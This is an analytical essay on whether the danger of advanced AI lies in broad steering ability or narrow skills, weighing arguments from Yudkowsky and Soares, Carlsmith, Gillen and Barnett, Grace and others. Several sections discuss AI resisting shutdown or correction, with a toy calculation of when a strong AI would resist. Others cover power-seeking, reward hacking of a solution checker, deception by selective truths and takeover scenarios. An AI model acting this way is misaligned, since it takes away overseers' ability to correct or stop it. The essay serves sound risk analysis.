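# Is the danger of advanced AI its broad capacity to steer outcomes, or its narrow skills?

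## What steering, breadth and narrow skill mean

Researchers who think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe disagree about which of its properties would make it dangerous. Much of the argument concerns steering, which means choosing actions that bring the world into a preferred state despite obstacles. Chess programs do this in a small way, and generals and executives of large companies do it too. People can steer in many domains, including ones they never prepared for, and researchers disagree about how much of the danger would come from an AI that could do the same.

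Some researchers hold that this breadth is the danger, and that no single skill, such as hacking or biology, explains it. Others say that an AI needs autonomy as well as ability to be dangerous, so developers could build the ability and leave the autonomy out. A third camp thinks that narrow skills are enough to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody builds an AI that can steer outcomes broadly. Some sceptics doubt that more intelligence adds much to the ability to steer outcomes over long periods. Whether these views contradict one another depends a good deal on what their holders mean by a few words.

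### Prediction, steering and destination

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the danger of advanced AI is its broad capacity to steer outcomes. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction means assigning high probability in advance to what one then observes. Yudkowsky and Soares define both by what a system does, not how it works inside, just as a rocket motor and a hamster's muscles can both be called "engines" because they turn another form of energy into motion.

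Trainers can grade predictions objectively by scoring the logarithm of the probability a system gave to what happened. Under this rule, the system does best by reporting exactly what it believes, and its total score is the same whether it is asked about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two. Rewarding the system in proportion to the probability itself encourages overconfidence. If the system thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky, an honest report scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a false report of certainty scores 0.8. (The supplement prints 0.64 for the honest report, which leaves out the second product.) Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable predictors with the same starting information to end up with similar predictions, because there is one good way to score predictions and one world to check them against.

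To judge how well a system steers, an observer has to know its destination, the outcome it steers towards. A diner who ends up with a pineapple pizza has steered well if she likes pineapple and badly if she hates it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem formalises this point. Roughly, it implies that an agent pursuing some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function that fixes how it trades one outcome against another. Observers can check the probabilities against the world, but the utility function is a free parameter. Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case for alarm on the claim that destinations, unlike predictions, do not converge as systems improve. The definitions require only that skill and destination are separate facts about a system, as they are for two able generals on opposite sides of a war.

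Predicting and steering are harder to separate in real machines. Someone who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to design an experiment and change the plan when the magnets prove too weak, both of which are steering. A developer who tries to build a pure predictor may therefore end up with a machine that can also steer to some extent.

### The chess engine and the person with a computer

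Stockfish is a free chess program that plays better than any human. The online essay *Steering systems* compares it with a person in a room who has written instructions and a computer connected to the internet. Both steer. Stockfish has the same destination at its lowest and highest levels, checkmating the opponent, and differs only in how well it gets there. One could also test the "despite obstacles" part of the definition by forbidding it certain openings and seeing whether it still wins.

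The person's instructions might be to have groceries delivered, build a house, or eradicate malaria. The person can take a remote job as a programmer and use the salary to hire people to carry bricks or run clinics, rather than doing the work themselves.

In the essay, a system's initial action set consists of the actions open to it at the start. For Stockfish, these are the legal moves from the opening position, and playing chess never gives it actions outside chess. For the person, they are everything someone can do with a web browser. That set is already large, and it grows because the first month's wages make possible actions that were out of reach on the first day.

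Yudkowsky describes the same limit in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Removing the opponent's queen from the board by hand or shooting the opponent would count as creative in real life, he notes, but the rules of chess make both illegal. Stockfish does neither, but this isn't evidence of restraint, because it can only choose chess moves. Even with control of a web browser, it would still be harmless, because its search represents only chess positions. Its small action set and its narrow skill are therefore separate limits, and an engineer could remove the first in an afternoon without changing the second.

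A narrow skill is high performance on one bounded kind of task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives Deep Blue as its prime example. The IBM machine beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not apply its ability to any unrelated problem. Broad steering works across many domains, including ones for which nobody prepared the system. Breadth is distinct from strength, as the research group Dovetail explains in *Domain-limited optimization*, because a system might be arbitrarily strong along a few dimensions of the world and have no control over the rest. Dovetail hypothesizes that people could build very powerful systems of this kind safely.

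A broad steerer can use a narrow skill it lacks whenever someone makes a tool for it available. For example, a person who plays chess badly can download Stockfish and win, but Stockfish can't use a person's broader abilities in the same way. A person who wants to kill people can also use a narrow AI, and the two together will then steer broadly even though the AI alone does not.

Autonomy means acting towards an outcome without a person choosing or approving the steps. A skilled system need not be autonomous. Stockfish's chess is equally good whether it plays a whole game unattended or suggests moves for a human player to accept or ignore. If a supervisor had to approve every email, the person in the room would lose most of their autonomy but would be just as clever.

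Power is the resources, access and authority that an agent has, as distinct from its ability to use them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) wrote that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle on a desert island. His skill would be the same in both places, but he would have less power on the island. An agent can also have power and fail to use it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "requisite variety" from cybernetics for a system's capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of its goals. The term covers both the physical force available to the system and whether its decision-making uses all of that force. People confuse ability with power because an agent can use ability to gain power, as the person with the computer does after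 starting with almost none.

The last basic term is horizon, which means how far ahead, in time or in steps, a plan reaches before anyone can judge its success. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. A grocery delivery has a horizon of hours, while a campaign against malaria has one of decades. A broad system can have a short horizon, and a narrow system can have a long one.

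### Optimisation power in bits

How would one put a number on steering? Yudkowsky proposed a way in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all the outcomes that could have happened, together with the system's order of preference among them. Find the share of outcomes that the system would rank at least as high as the one it got. That share, p, is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. The optimisation power is then

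bits = log₂(1/p).

An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, a system that gets its first choice scores 10 bits, one that gets its fourth choice scores 8, and one that gets an outcome in the middle of its ranking scores 1. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, so 20 bits corresponds to an outcome in roughly the best one in a million.

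The measure is appealing because it applies to any system, regardless of how it works internally, and can compare systems with different preferences, since it scores each against its own. It also fits how people recognise steering in practice. An opponent of Deep Blue could predict that the machine would win without being able to predict its next move.

Commenters under Yudkowsky's own posts quickly pointed out many of the measure's weaknesses. The score depends on how one counts the possible outcomes, and outside games there is seldom an obvious way to count them. It also leaves out effort, so an exhaustive search through every possibility scores as well as a brilliant guess. One commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gave the example of a program asked for ten million binary digits such that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success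 counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a beginner can write the program in a few lines. If the program must instead produce ten million digits that play as a pleasant song, far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a human sees the short program at once, and that it would be the harder task for a searcher who tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of improbability, but it implies that improbability and difficulty are different things.

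Yudkowsky's remedy was to divide the bits by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense and argued for describing how output varies with each kind of input, as economists do for a factory. Yudkowsky granted that his division was "handwaving" and said he might have to settle for ranking systems with the same resources. He also accepted that nobody can calculate the exact figure for any real-world problem.

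Measuring optimisation power in bits has two omissions that matter more for the question of danger. Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Bits alone don't distinguish them, since a billionaire and a genius who obtain the same rare outcome get the same score. A score in one domain also doesn't show how well a system would do in others, and a chess engine can score many bits by playing only chess. Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", of which bits measure only the optimization.

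### Universal intelligence

Breadth is at the centre of the other well-known measure. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin from an informal definition: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They model an agent as anything that receives observations and rewards and sends back actions. An environment is anything that answers those actions with further observations and rewards, so that a game, a puzzle or a job all qualify. The agent's score V in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which by construction never exceeds 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

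Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence: an intelligent agent in an unknown situation ought to bet on simple regularities, so a test should reward agents that do.

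Deep Blue scores low on this measure. It does very well at chess, but chess has little weight because it is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. In other environments Deep Blue scores almost nothing. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. They note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it.

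A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let there be three environments with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the other two, which gives 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A generalist scores 0.6 in all three, which gives 0.6 × 7/8 = 0.525, and the generalist wins. Now move 0.03 of weight from the second environment to the first, so that the weights are 0.53, 0.22 and 0.125. The generalist still has 0.525, because the weights add up to the same total as before. The specialist has 0.53 and comes out ahead. Neither agent has changed in any way. (A specialist whose one skill lay in the third environment would score only 0.125 under the original weights, and it would take a large change to rescue it. Deep Blue is closer to that position.)

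The full measure has the same problem in a worse form. A program's length depends on the language it is written in (formally, on the reference machine), and no choice has been generally accepted as the natural one. Legg and Hutter thought that reasonable choices would differ little. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice is restricted. Hutter himself later went much further, with Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They considered AIXI, the hypothetical agent with the highest possible score, and described an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, and AIXI's score falls to nearly zero. A related construction puts almost any agent near the top, including one that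 does nothing. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural but still conclude that the score is subjective.

Even with an agreed reference machine, an agent's score would depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, too few to describe the stock markets, governments and laboratories that an AI would have to steer to do large-scale harm. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. That seems right here, because the sum captures what people mean by breadth, but the weights don't indicate which kinds of breadth are dangerous. The measure is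 also hard to use in practice, since no program can compute K exactly.

Legg and Hutter's measure also leaves out the agent's own goals, because the environment supplies the rewards that the agent pursues. An agent with a very high score would be good at reaching whatever goal it received, and its score would be the same whether or not that goal was benign. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) call this definition the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. That name is easily confused with Yudkowsky's measure in bits, on which a chess engine can score very high even if it scores very low on Legg and Hutter's sum.

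### Three readings of "source of risk"

Someone who calls broad steering the source of the risk from AI may mean that it is necessary for an AI catastrophe, so none will happen without it. They may mean that it is sufficient, so disaster follows once a system steers broadly and well enough. Or they may mean that it worsens dangers that would exist without it. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software is already dangerous, and more so if it can also choose targets, rent servers and recover when a plan fails.

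Different evidence would settle each claim. One credible route from a narrow tool to mass death would refute the necessity claim but not affect the other two. A broad steerer that people run for years without harm would refute the sufficiency claim, at least in its unqualified form. The multiplier claim is a matter of degree and is compatible with the view that narrow skills are dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that some danger has a 1 per cent chance of killing millions without broad steering and a 3 per cent chance with it. Broad steering then accounts for two thirds of the risk, and the other third would remain without it.

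Yudkowsky's early writing contains more than one of these claims. In *Optimization* he called the notion of a powerful optimisation process "necessary and sufficient to a discussion" of AI that could harm or benefit humanity globally. Strictly, this is about which concept the discussion needs. But he went on to claim that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future could not do much harm or good, which makes a strong ability to steer necessary for either. That claim is easier to challenge, because it overlooks people who can do the steering themselves and need only a tool. The claim that this ability is sufficient needs extra premises, since the ability alone doesn't determine which outcomes an AI steers toward or which actions it can take. *Steering systems* supplies one such premise by predicting that developers will give these systems as many initial actions as the systems can use.

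### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, a person supplies the aim and the AI supplies the ability. In loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Chin and colleagues report that writers on AI risk commonly treat misuse and misalignment as separate categories, place loss of control close to misalignment, and add a category of structural risks. Whether a catastrophe comes from misuse or loss of control affects how broad the AI's abilities must be. A misuser can do the broad steering, such as choosing the target and hiring help, and may want only one skill from the AI. When nobody is directing the system, it has to do any steering itself.

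The definition of loss of control can settle this question by accident. One definition that Chin and colleagues quote describes it as the failure of human oversight to constrain "an autonomous, general-purpose AI", which makes both breadth and autonomy necessary before any case is examined. They themselves define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it and with systems far below superintelligence. The plainer definition, that people can no longer correct or stop the systems, leaves the question open. A self-copying computer worm has no breadth, but it can be very hard to stop. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap, because a person may give an AI agent a criminal task and then find that they cannot stop it.

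## The case that broad steering is the source of the danger

The best-known argument that broad steering is dangerous concerns loss of control, not misuse. Yudkowsky and Soares make it at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A shorter version is MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Other writers have defended parts of the argument separately. Put together, it has five premises:

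1. The tasks people most want advanced AI to do, such as curing cancer, are open-ended and throw up obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system that completes such tasks must be good at overcoming obstacles in general, and must return to the same outcome after each one.
3. If people want a different outcome, their attempts to correct the system or switch it off are obstacles too, and the system can apply the same skill to them.
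4. Becoming better at steering does not bring a system's destination any closer to what people want.
5. An agent somewhat more capable than people could rearrange the physical world drastically.

If all five hold, an AI that steers outcomes broadly and skilfully toward the wrong goal could take control from people and keep it. Under this argument, such an AI is sufficient for catastrophe, but a narrower tool might also be able to cause one. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

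The argument depends most on its premise that people could not correct the AI. Engineers often release machines with faults and repair them when the faults show. An AI that steers toward a bad outcome would be one more faulty machine if people could still repair it. According to the argument, they couldn't, because the broad ability to steer outcomes that makes the system worth building would also let it prevent repairs.

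### Open-ended tasks

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, give the fullest argument that open-ended work requires a general ability to overcome obstacles. They call a task "hard" if only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions would succeed, people can describe it only by its outcome, and it keeps requiring new and varied skills. Curing cancer is hard, but baking a cake from exact instructions is not, because the steps are already worked out. The Manhattan Project shows the need for new skills, since during its three years scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate complicated integrals.

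A long project can go wrong in too many ways for a developer to prepare every response in advance. Suppose a project has 30 stages, each can go wrong in ten ways, and the right response depends on everything that has happened so far. There are then 10³⁰ histories to prepare for, although the project will follow only one. A system that works out its response when it meets each obstacle needs only 30 responses. Gillen and Barnett add that a prepared list would fail against any kind of obstacle its makers hadn't thought of. They conclude that the system has to keep aiming for the outcome and work out, each time, what would still achieve it.

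They call such a system approximately consequentialist. Write a for its early actions, s for the later state of the world and g for success. A goal is purely consequentialist if

P(g | s, a) = P(g | s).

When a goal concerns only outcomes, an observer who knows how the world turned out can tell whether the system succeeded without knowing what it did along the way. But whether a system has kept a rule such as "never kill" depends on its actions. Gillen and Barnett expect real systems to combine both kinds of goal and to be far from perfect, like a walking robot that recovers from a poke but not from being knocked flat.

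Supervising an AI also takes more human effort when the task is hard. An AI doing new science would have to learn facts and skills that its training left out. A person could choose what it learns, but would have to understand both the problem and what the AI lacks, and research would then go little faster than it does now. If the person approved whatever the AI asked to learn, the AI would be choosing what it learns.

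Soares makes a related argument from behaviour alone in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He was answering people who thought that chatbots had refuted the old predictions of goal-driven AI, because the chatbots of the time didn't seem to want anything. Soares pointed out that they were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and claimed that this was more or less the same fact as their apparent lack of wants. He says an AI "wants" an outcome, in the behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, he writes, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

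Soares calls the connection almost a tautology, and with this definition it nearly is, because a system that finishes long tasks in an unpredictable world must keep heading for the same outcome when something goes wrong. But this only shows that the system "wants" the outcome of the task it is doing. A language model might get past every obstacle to booking a flight and then drop the flight as soon as the user asks for a train. The danger requires a system that keeps pursuing an outcome even when people try to redirect it, and Soares's definition doesn't imply that. He also claims that a system trained towards one outcome may end up steering towards others that merely accompanied it in training, but by his own account he gives even less argument for this.

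There is a little evidence that handling obstacles and completing long tasks go together, as Soares would expect. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on an adaptability test modelled on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and three other tests correlated at above 0.8. But better models tend to do better on most tests, so even largely unrelated abilities could correlate highly. The results also provide no evidence on whether an adaptable agent resists correction.

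### Human correction as an obstacle

MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who stands in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Switching the AI off is also an obstacle, and so is changing its goal, because an AI that pursues something else will probably not get the ball up the hill. This requires only that the AI is capable and that its goal is easier to reach while it is running, not that it has an instinct for survival.

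In a toy calculation, a strong AI resists being switched off while a weak one with the same values complies. Let p be the chance that the AI finishes its task if it keeps running, s the chance that people try to switch it off, and r the chance that resisting them would work. Resistance then raises the chance of finishing by p × s × r. If p is 0.9 and s is 0.3, resistance gains 0.027 for a weak system with r at 0.1, and 0.243 for a strong one with r at 0.9. If both systems also give resistance a penalty of 0.1 on the same scale, the weak one will comply and the strong one will resist. Years of good behaviour from weak systems would therefore be poor evidence about strong ones. However, a penalty of 0.3 would keep both systems compliant, since the gain can't exceed 0.27 with these values of p and s.

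A reviewer on the forum LessWrong thought that Soares's essay ignored the possibility that developers could instil such an aversion and make it last, along with other reasons for hope. An AI could want to finish a long task but, like people, also want to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority. Developers might also build an AI whose drive to finish tasks never leads it to turn on its operators, or they might decline to build AIs that pursue long-range goals on their own.

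Gillen and Barnett accept that constraints are possible but doubt that simple ones would hold. If developers forbid an AI to make false statements, it can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A better rule would forbid it to make people's beliefs less accurate, but that is a rule about outcomes, which brings back the problem of specifying the right outcome. A system that searches creatively for ways to reach its goal will also tend to find loopholes in any constraint. This is a good reason to distrust a list of prohibitions, but a weaker reason to distrust a system that also cares about their purpose, because that system would not be looking for loopholes.

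### Carlsmith's three conditions

A more guarded version of the argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system beats the best people at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
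- **Agentic planning.** It uses a model of the world to choose plans that serve its objectives, and it carries them out.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to show what would follow if it gained or lost power, for instance if it had more computers or if people tried to turn it off.

He includes each condition for a reason. Without advanced capability, an AI's attempts to gain power would not be worth worrying about. Without planning, the usefulness of power would not affect what it did. And without strategic awareness, it couldn't recognise that power was useful. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the board.

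Carlsmith's capability condition requires less breadth than Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. An AI could meet it by excelling only at hacking, for example, or only at persuasion. The breadth in Carlsmith's account is mostly in the system's model of the world, which has to include people, institutions and the system's own position among them.

Carlsmith argues that people would build such systems mainly because they are useful. Planning helps an agent reach a particular result in a complex, unfamiliar setting that allows little trial and error, as selling a product or running an experiment often requires. Strategic awareness helps it understand what is going on and deal with people. He adds that the most efficient way to automate many tasks may be to train one general planner and adapt it to each of them, and that training on internet text already gives a system plenty of information about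 its own situation. Planning and awareness may also appear as unintended by-products of training for something else.

Carlsmith is cautious about all of this because he thinks people have a poor record of predicting that an AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, managed with very little broad understanding of their situation, though one might have expected them to need it. He would be substantially reassured if systems without planning and strategic awareness turned out to be just as useful.

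The step from these conditions to danger relies on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same kinds of power, because power helps with nearly any goal. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends power to one town instead of two. It could do a lot of harm, but it would be far less dangerous than a system that also hacked into more computers or stopped people from taking the grid back. He gives a rudimentary example of instrumental convergence from OpenAI, which trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a room with movable blocks and ramps. The agents learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps, although their rewards depended only on who saw whom. The experimenters weren't trying to discourage this behaviour,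 so the experiment can't show how hard it would be to prevent.

Critics reply that plenty of intelligent people have no wish to conquer anything. Carlsmith answers that most people live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws and moral constraints that make power hard to pursue. Most people wouldn't spend their lives trying to found a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI far more capable than the people around it would find many forms of power that easy to get, so people's lack of interest in conquest is weak evidence about how it would behave. This doesn't show that developers would fail to train an AI to leave easy power alone, and Carlsmith says this part of the argument is one of the most likely places for its abstractions to mislead. He first put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070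 at about 5 per cent, then raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

### Accuracy converges, destinations do not

The argument so far applies only to an AI that steers toward the wrong outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI because, as they put it, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." When an AI predicts the next frame from a camera pointed at the sky, more data and computing power will often remove its mistakes, because each prediction can be checked against the actual frame.

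Steering has no equivalent correction. A more capable system will reach its goal more reliably, whatever that goal is. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that good methods of steering may be much the same for everyone, as driving lessons are the same wherever the pupil wants to go. They claim only that getting better at steering doesn't change a system's goal.

How much support the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives them depends on its exact form. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles, and it assumes that the agent's preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles. If it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N. If M lies between L and N in its ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. And if it prefers L to M, it still does when someone mixes both with the same chance of N. Given these conditions, there is a utility function u such that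 the agent prefers L to M exactly when

E[u(L)] > E[u(M)],

where E stands for the average weighted by probability. The preferences fix u except for its zero point and its scale. An agent that breaks the conditions can lose out for nothing. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, hold the original fruit and be three pence poorer.

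The theorem allows an agent to value anything, but it proves only a limited amount about AI. It takes probabilities as given, so deriving an agent's beliefs from its choices requires related results, which Yudkowsky and Soares also use. It doesn't show that any real machine meets its conditions, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no finite mind could be perfectly efficient. It also doesn't show which utility functions training will produce. The mathematics doesn't restrict u, but that doesn't make u random in practice, just as English grammar allows all sorts of sentences but people mostly say ordinary things.

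Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a deeper objection in 2018. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. A function like this can be built for any behaviour, so we can't predict what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. The danger comes from a utility function about how the world turns out, and coherence theorems (the family of results that includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's) give no reason to expect an AI to have one.

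Shah's objection shows that goal-directed AI can't be derived from the theorem alone, but it is much weaker against the argument from open-ended tasks. People will choose systems that cure diseases and make money over a robot that twitches, and Gillen and Barnett base their conclusion on what it takes to achieve such results in the world. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation.

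### How goal-directed is dangerous?

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, thinks the argument depends on a vague term. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the "goal-directedness" customers want may not be the kind that makes an AI try to control everything. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) A perfect utility maximiser would have reason to seize any resource that could help it. But perfect maximisation takes more computation than any real machine can do, so every real system falls somewhere between a thermostat and a perfect maximiser. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might keep a house tidy for years without ever looking for new ways to do so, let alone seizing resources to do it better.

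She also doubts that incoherent systems will reliably become maximisers by fixing their inconsistencies. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences still form a circle. She adds that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If strong maximisers are as hazardous as the argument implies, they will also cause smaller accidents, which will give customers a reason to buy safer systems.

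The obvious reply to Grace is that a robot made of reflexes could never cure cancer. Grace says it would not find new routes to its goal, and Gillen and Barnett use "hard task" to mean one that requires finding new routes. They agree that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and claim only that a system able to do such work must be far enough along the spectrum. That is a fair answer for the most ambitious tasks, but it doesn't establish how goal-directed a system must be to be dangerous. As Grace points out, nobody has measured either the pressure towards goal-directedness or the amount needed for disaster.

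Her second challenge concerns the goals an AI would steer toward. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this with leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never do. An AI that learned human values as well as image generators have learned faces might end up close enough to them. She also notes that only an AI with very long-range goals has much reason to take over the world, and that people, who seldom plan a century ahead, may not train AIs to do so.

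Those who expect AI to steer towards the wrong outcomes answer that an AI can know what people value without pursuing it. MIRI compares training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste stopped serving its original purpose once people could make junk food. Gillen and Barnett give a more mechanical example, in which an AI learns to solve puzzles and its trainers penalise it whenever it hacks the program that checks its solutions. The penalty may teach the AI not to cheat, or it may teach it the false belief that hacking the checker never works. Both lessons produce the same behaviour in training, but an AI with the false belief may start to cheat once it learns more about checkers.

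This shows how a system could pass every test and still have the wrong destination, though not how often that would happen. The premise that skill alone doesn't determine the destination seems sound. But the argument also requires the stronger claim that developers will fail to set the destination by other means. That claim is about training methods, and the theory of steering does little to support it.

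### A search tree built from harmless parts

In *Steering systems*, Max H, a contributor to LessWrong, sketches a machine that could be dangerous even if alignment research went well. It searches a tree of possible futures, much as a chess program searches possible moves, and has four parts. The initial action set is every command a program can send to a web browser. The world modeller takes a state of the world and an action, then predicts the next state and the actions available from there. The evaluation function scores any state, and could be a neural network, a formula or a person who rates written descriptions. The planner picks a few actions worth exploring and decides whether to carry out each one or only simulate it.

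A few lines of code connect the parts. The program scores the current state and stops if the score is high enough. If it isn't, the planner chooses some actions, the world modeller predicts where each one leads, and the program repeats the process from every predicted state. A person doing the planner's job might draw up ten plans and follow each of them one action at a time. After twenty steps they would have examined about 200 states, whereas nobody could search every possible sequence of clicks. The planner can drop a plan that is going badly or split a good one into variants. Carrying out some of the actions in the real world keeps the predictions from diverging from what actually happens.

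No single part steers the world. The world modeller only predicts what would happen, and the planner only suggests what to try. Researchers could examine each part and find it safe, yet the whole system steers. Someone could make it much better at steering by installing a newer world modeller or giving it more computing time or more starting money. None of these changes requires the system to become deceptive or reflect on itself. Max H notes that hundreds of engineers worked on the language model GPT-4, but that a single developer could write the code that turned such a model into an agent.

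Carlsmith describes a similar arrangement for automating a chief executive's planning. One system generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would judge them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. No single system has the goal of raising the company's earnings, but together the four raise them. People could make the arrangement safer by taking over some of the parts and acting as a check, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove them as they start to slow the system down.

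The sketch is a good argument that safety tests on components don't carry over to the system that contains them. But the planner is "harmless" only as long as nobody carries out its plans. It has to find courses of action that lead to high-scoring worlds, which is most of what steering requires, and the few lines of code mainly add autonomy. The world modeller also has to predict real events over many steps at least as well as a person can, and anyone who doubts that long-range forecasting can improve much will object to that requirement.

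Max H's pessimism also depends less than Yudkowsky and Soares's on which outcomes the machine steers toward. If researchers learned to give such a machine exactly the evaluation function they chose, they could easily specify a good future, but they could specify a bad one just as easily. A function that rewards worlds full of tiny molecular squiggles is probably simpler to write than one that captures human values. Somebody might run the bad function by mistake, or out of curiosity, believing they could always stop it.

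### How hard is it to rearrange the world?

All of this could be true of a machine that never managed to do much. In *Steering systems*, Max H suggests that the crux may be how hard it is, in absolute terms, to rearrange reality. He thinks it is easy, because the laws of physics seem to him to permit far more than the rules of chess do, and because people have already done so much with biotechnology and engineering. He expects a search like the one he describes to find plans involving engineered organisms, computer viruses or deception without going very deep in the tree, and he believes the dangerous ones need only slightly more than human ability. He recognises that other people think they would need far more, and he calls his own view an intuition, which he doesn't defend at length.

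As a minimum for what advanced AI could do, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, which fits about two hundred years of thought into each week. MIRI argues that such a nation would defeat the rest of humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

MIRI concedes that experiments take time, however fast the experimenters think. Suppose thinking takes up 90 per cent of a three-year project and testing takes up the rest. Speeding up the thinking 10,000-fold would make the project only about ten times faster, so it would still last nearly four months. MIRI replies that good thinkers need fewer tests. The designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real trials are so expensive, and a very fast mind could prepare for every project that way.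 If that cut the testing time by a further factor of ten, the project would take about eleven days. MIRI also expects such a system to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which go through their cycles faster than anything on a human scale. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how far thought can replace experiment, which probably varies a great deal between, say, writing software and testing a drug.

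Grace doubts that individual intelligence confers this kind of power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from knowledge that millions of people have built up and shared. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Forks are already about as good as they can be, and it may be impossible to forecast the weather much further ahead, however intelligent the forecaster.

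Grace's argument works well against a single AI slightly better than a person, but less well against MIRI's imaginary nation, which is a society and could start from most of what humans have written down. She accepts that large numbers of AI systems could outperform people, and that they would probably be better at absorbing information and coordinating. She thinks much would then depend on the rights, money and positions that people granted them, and Max H expects people to be generous.

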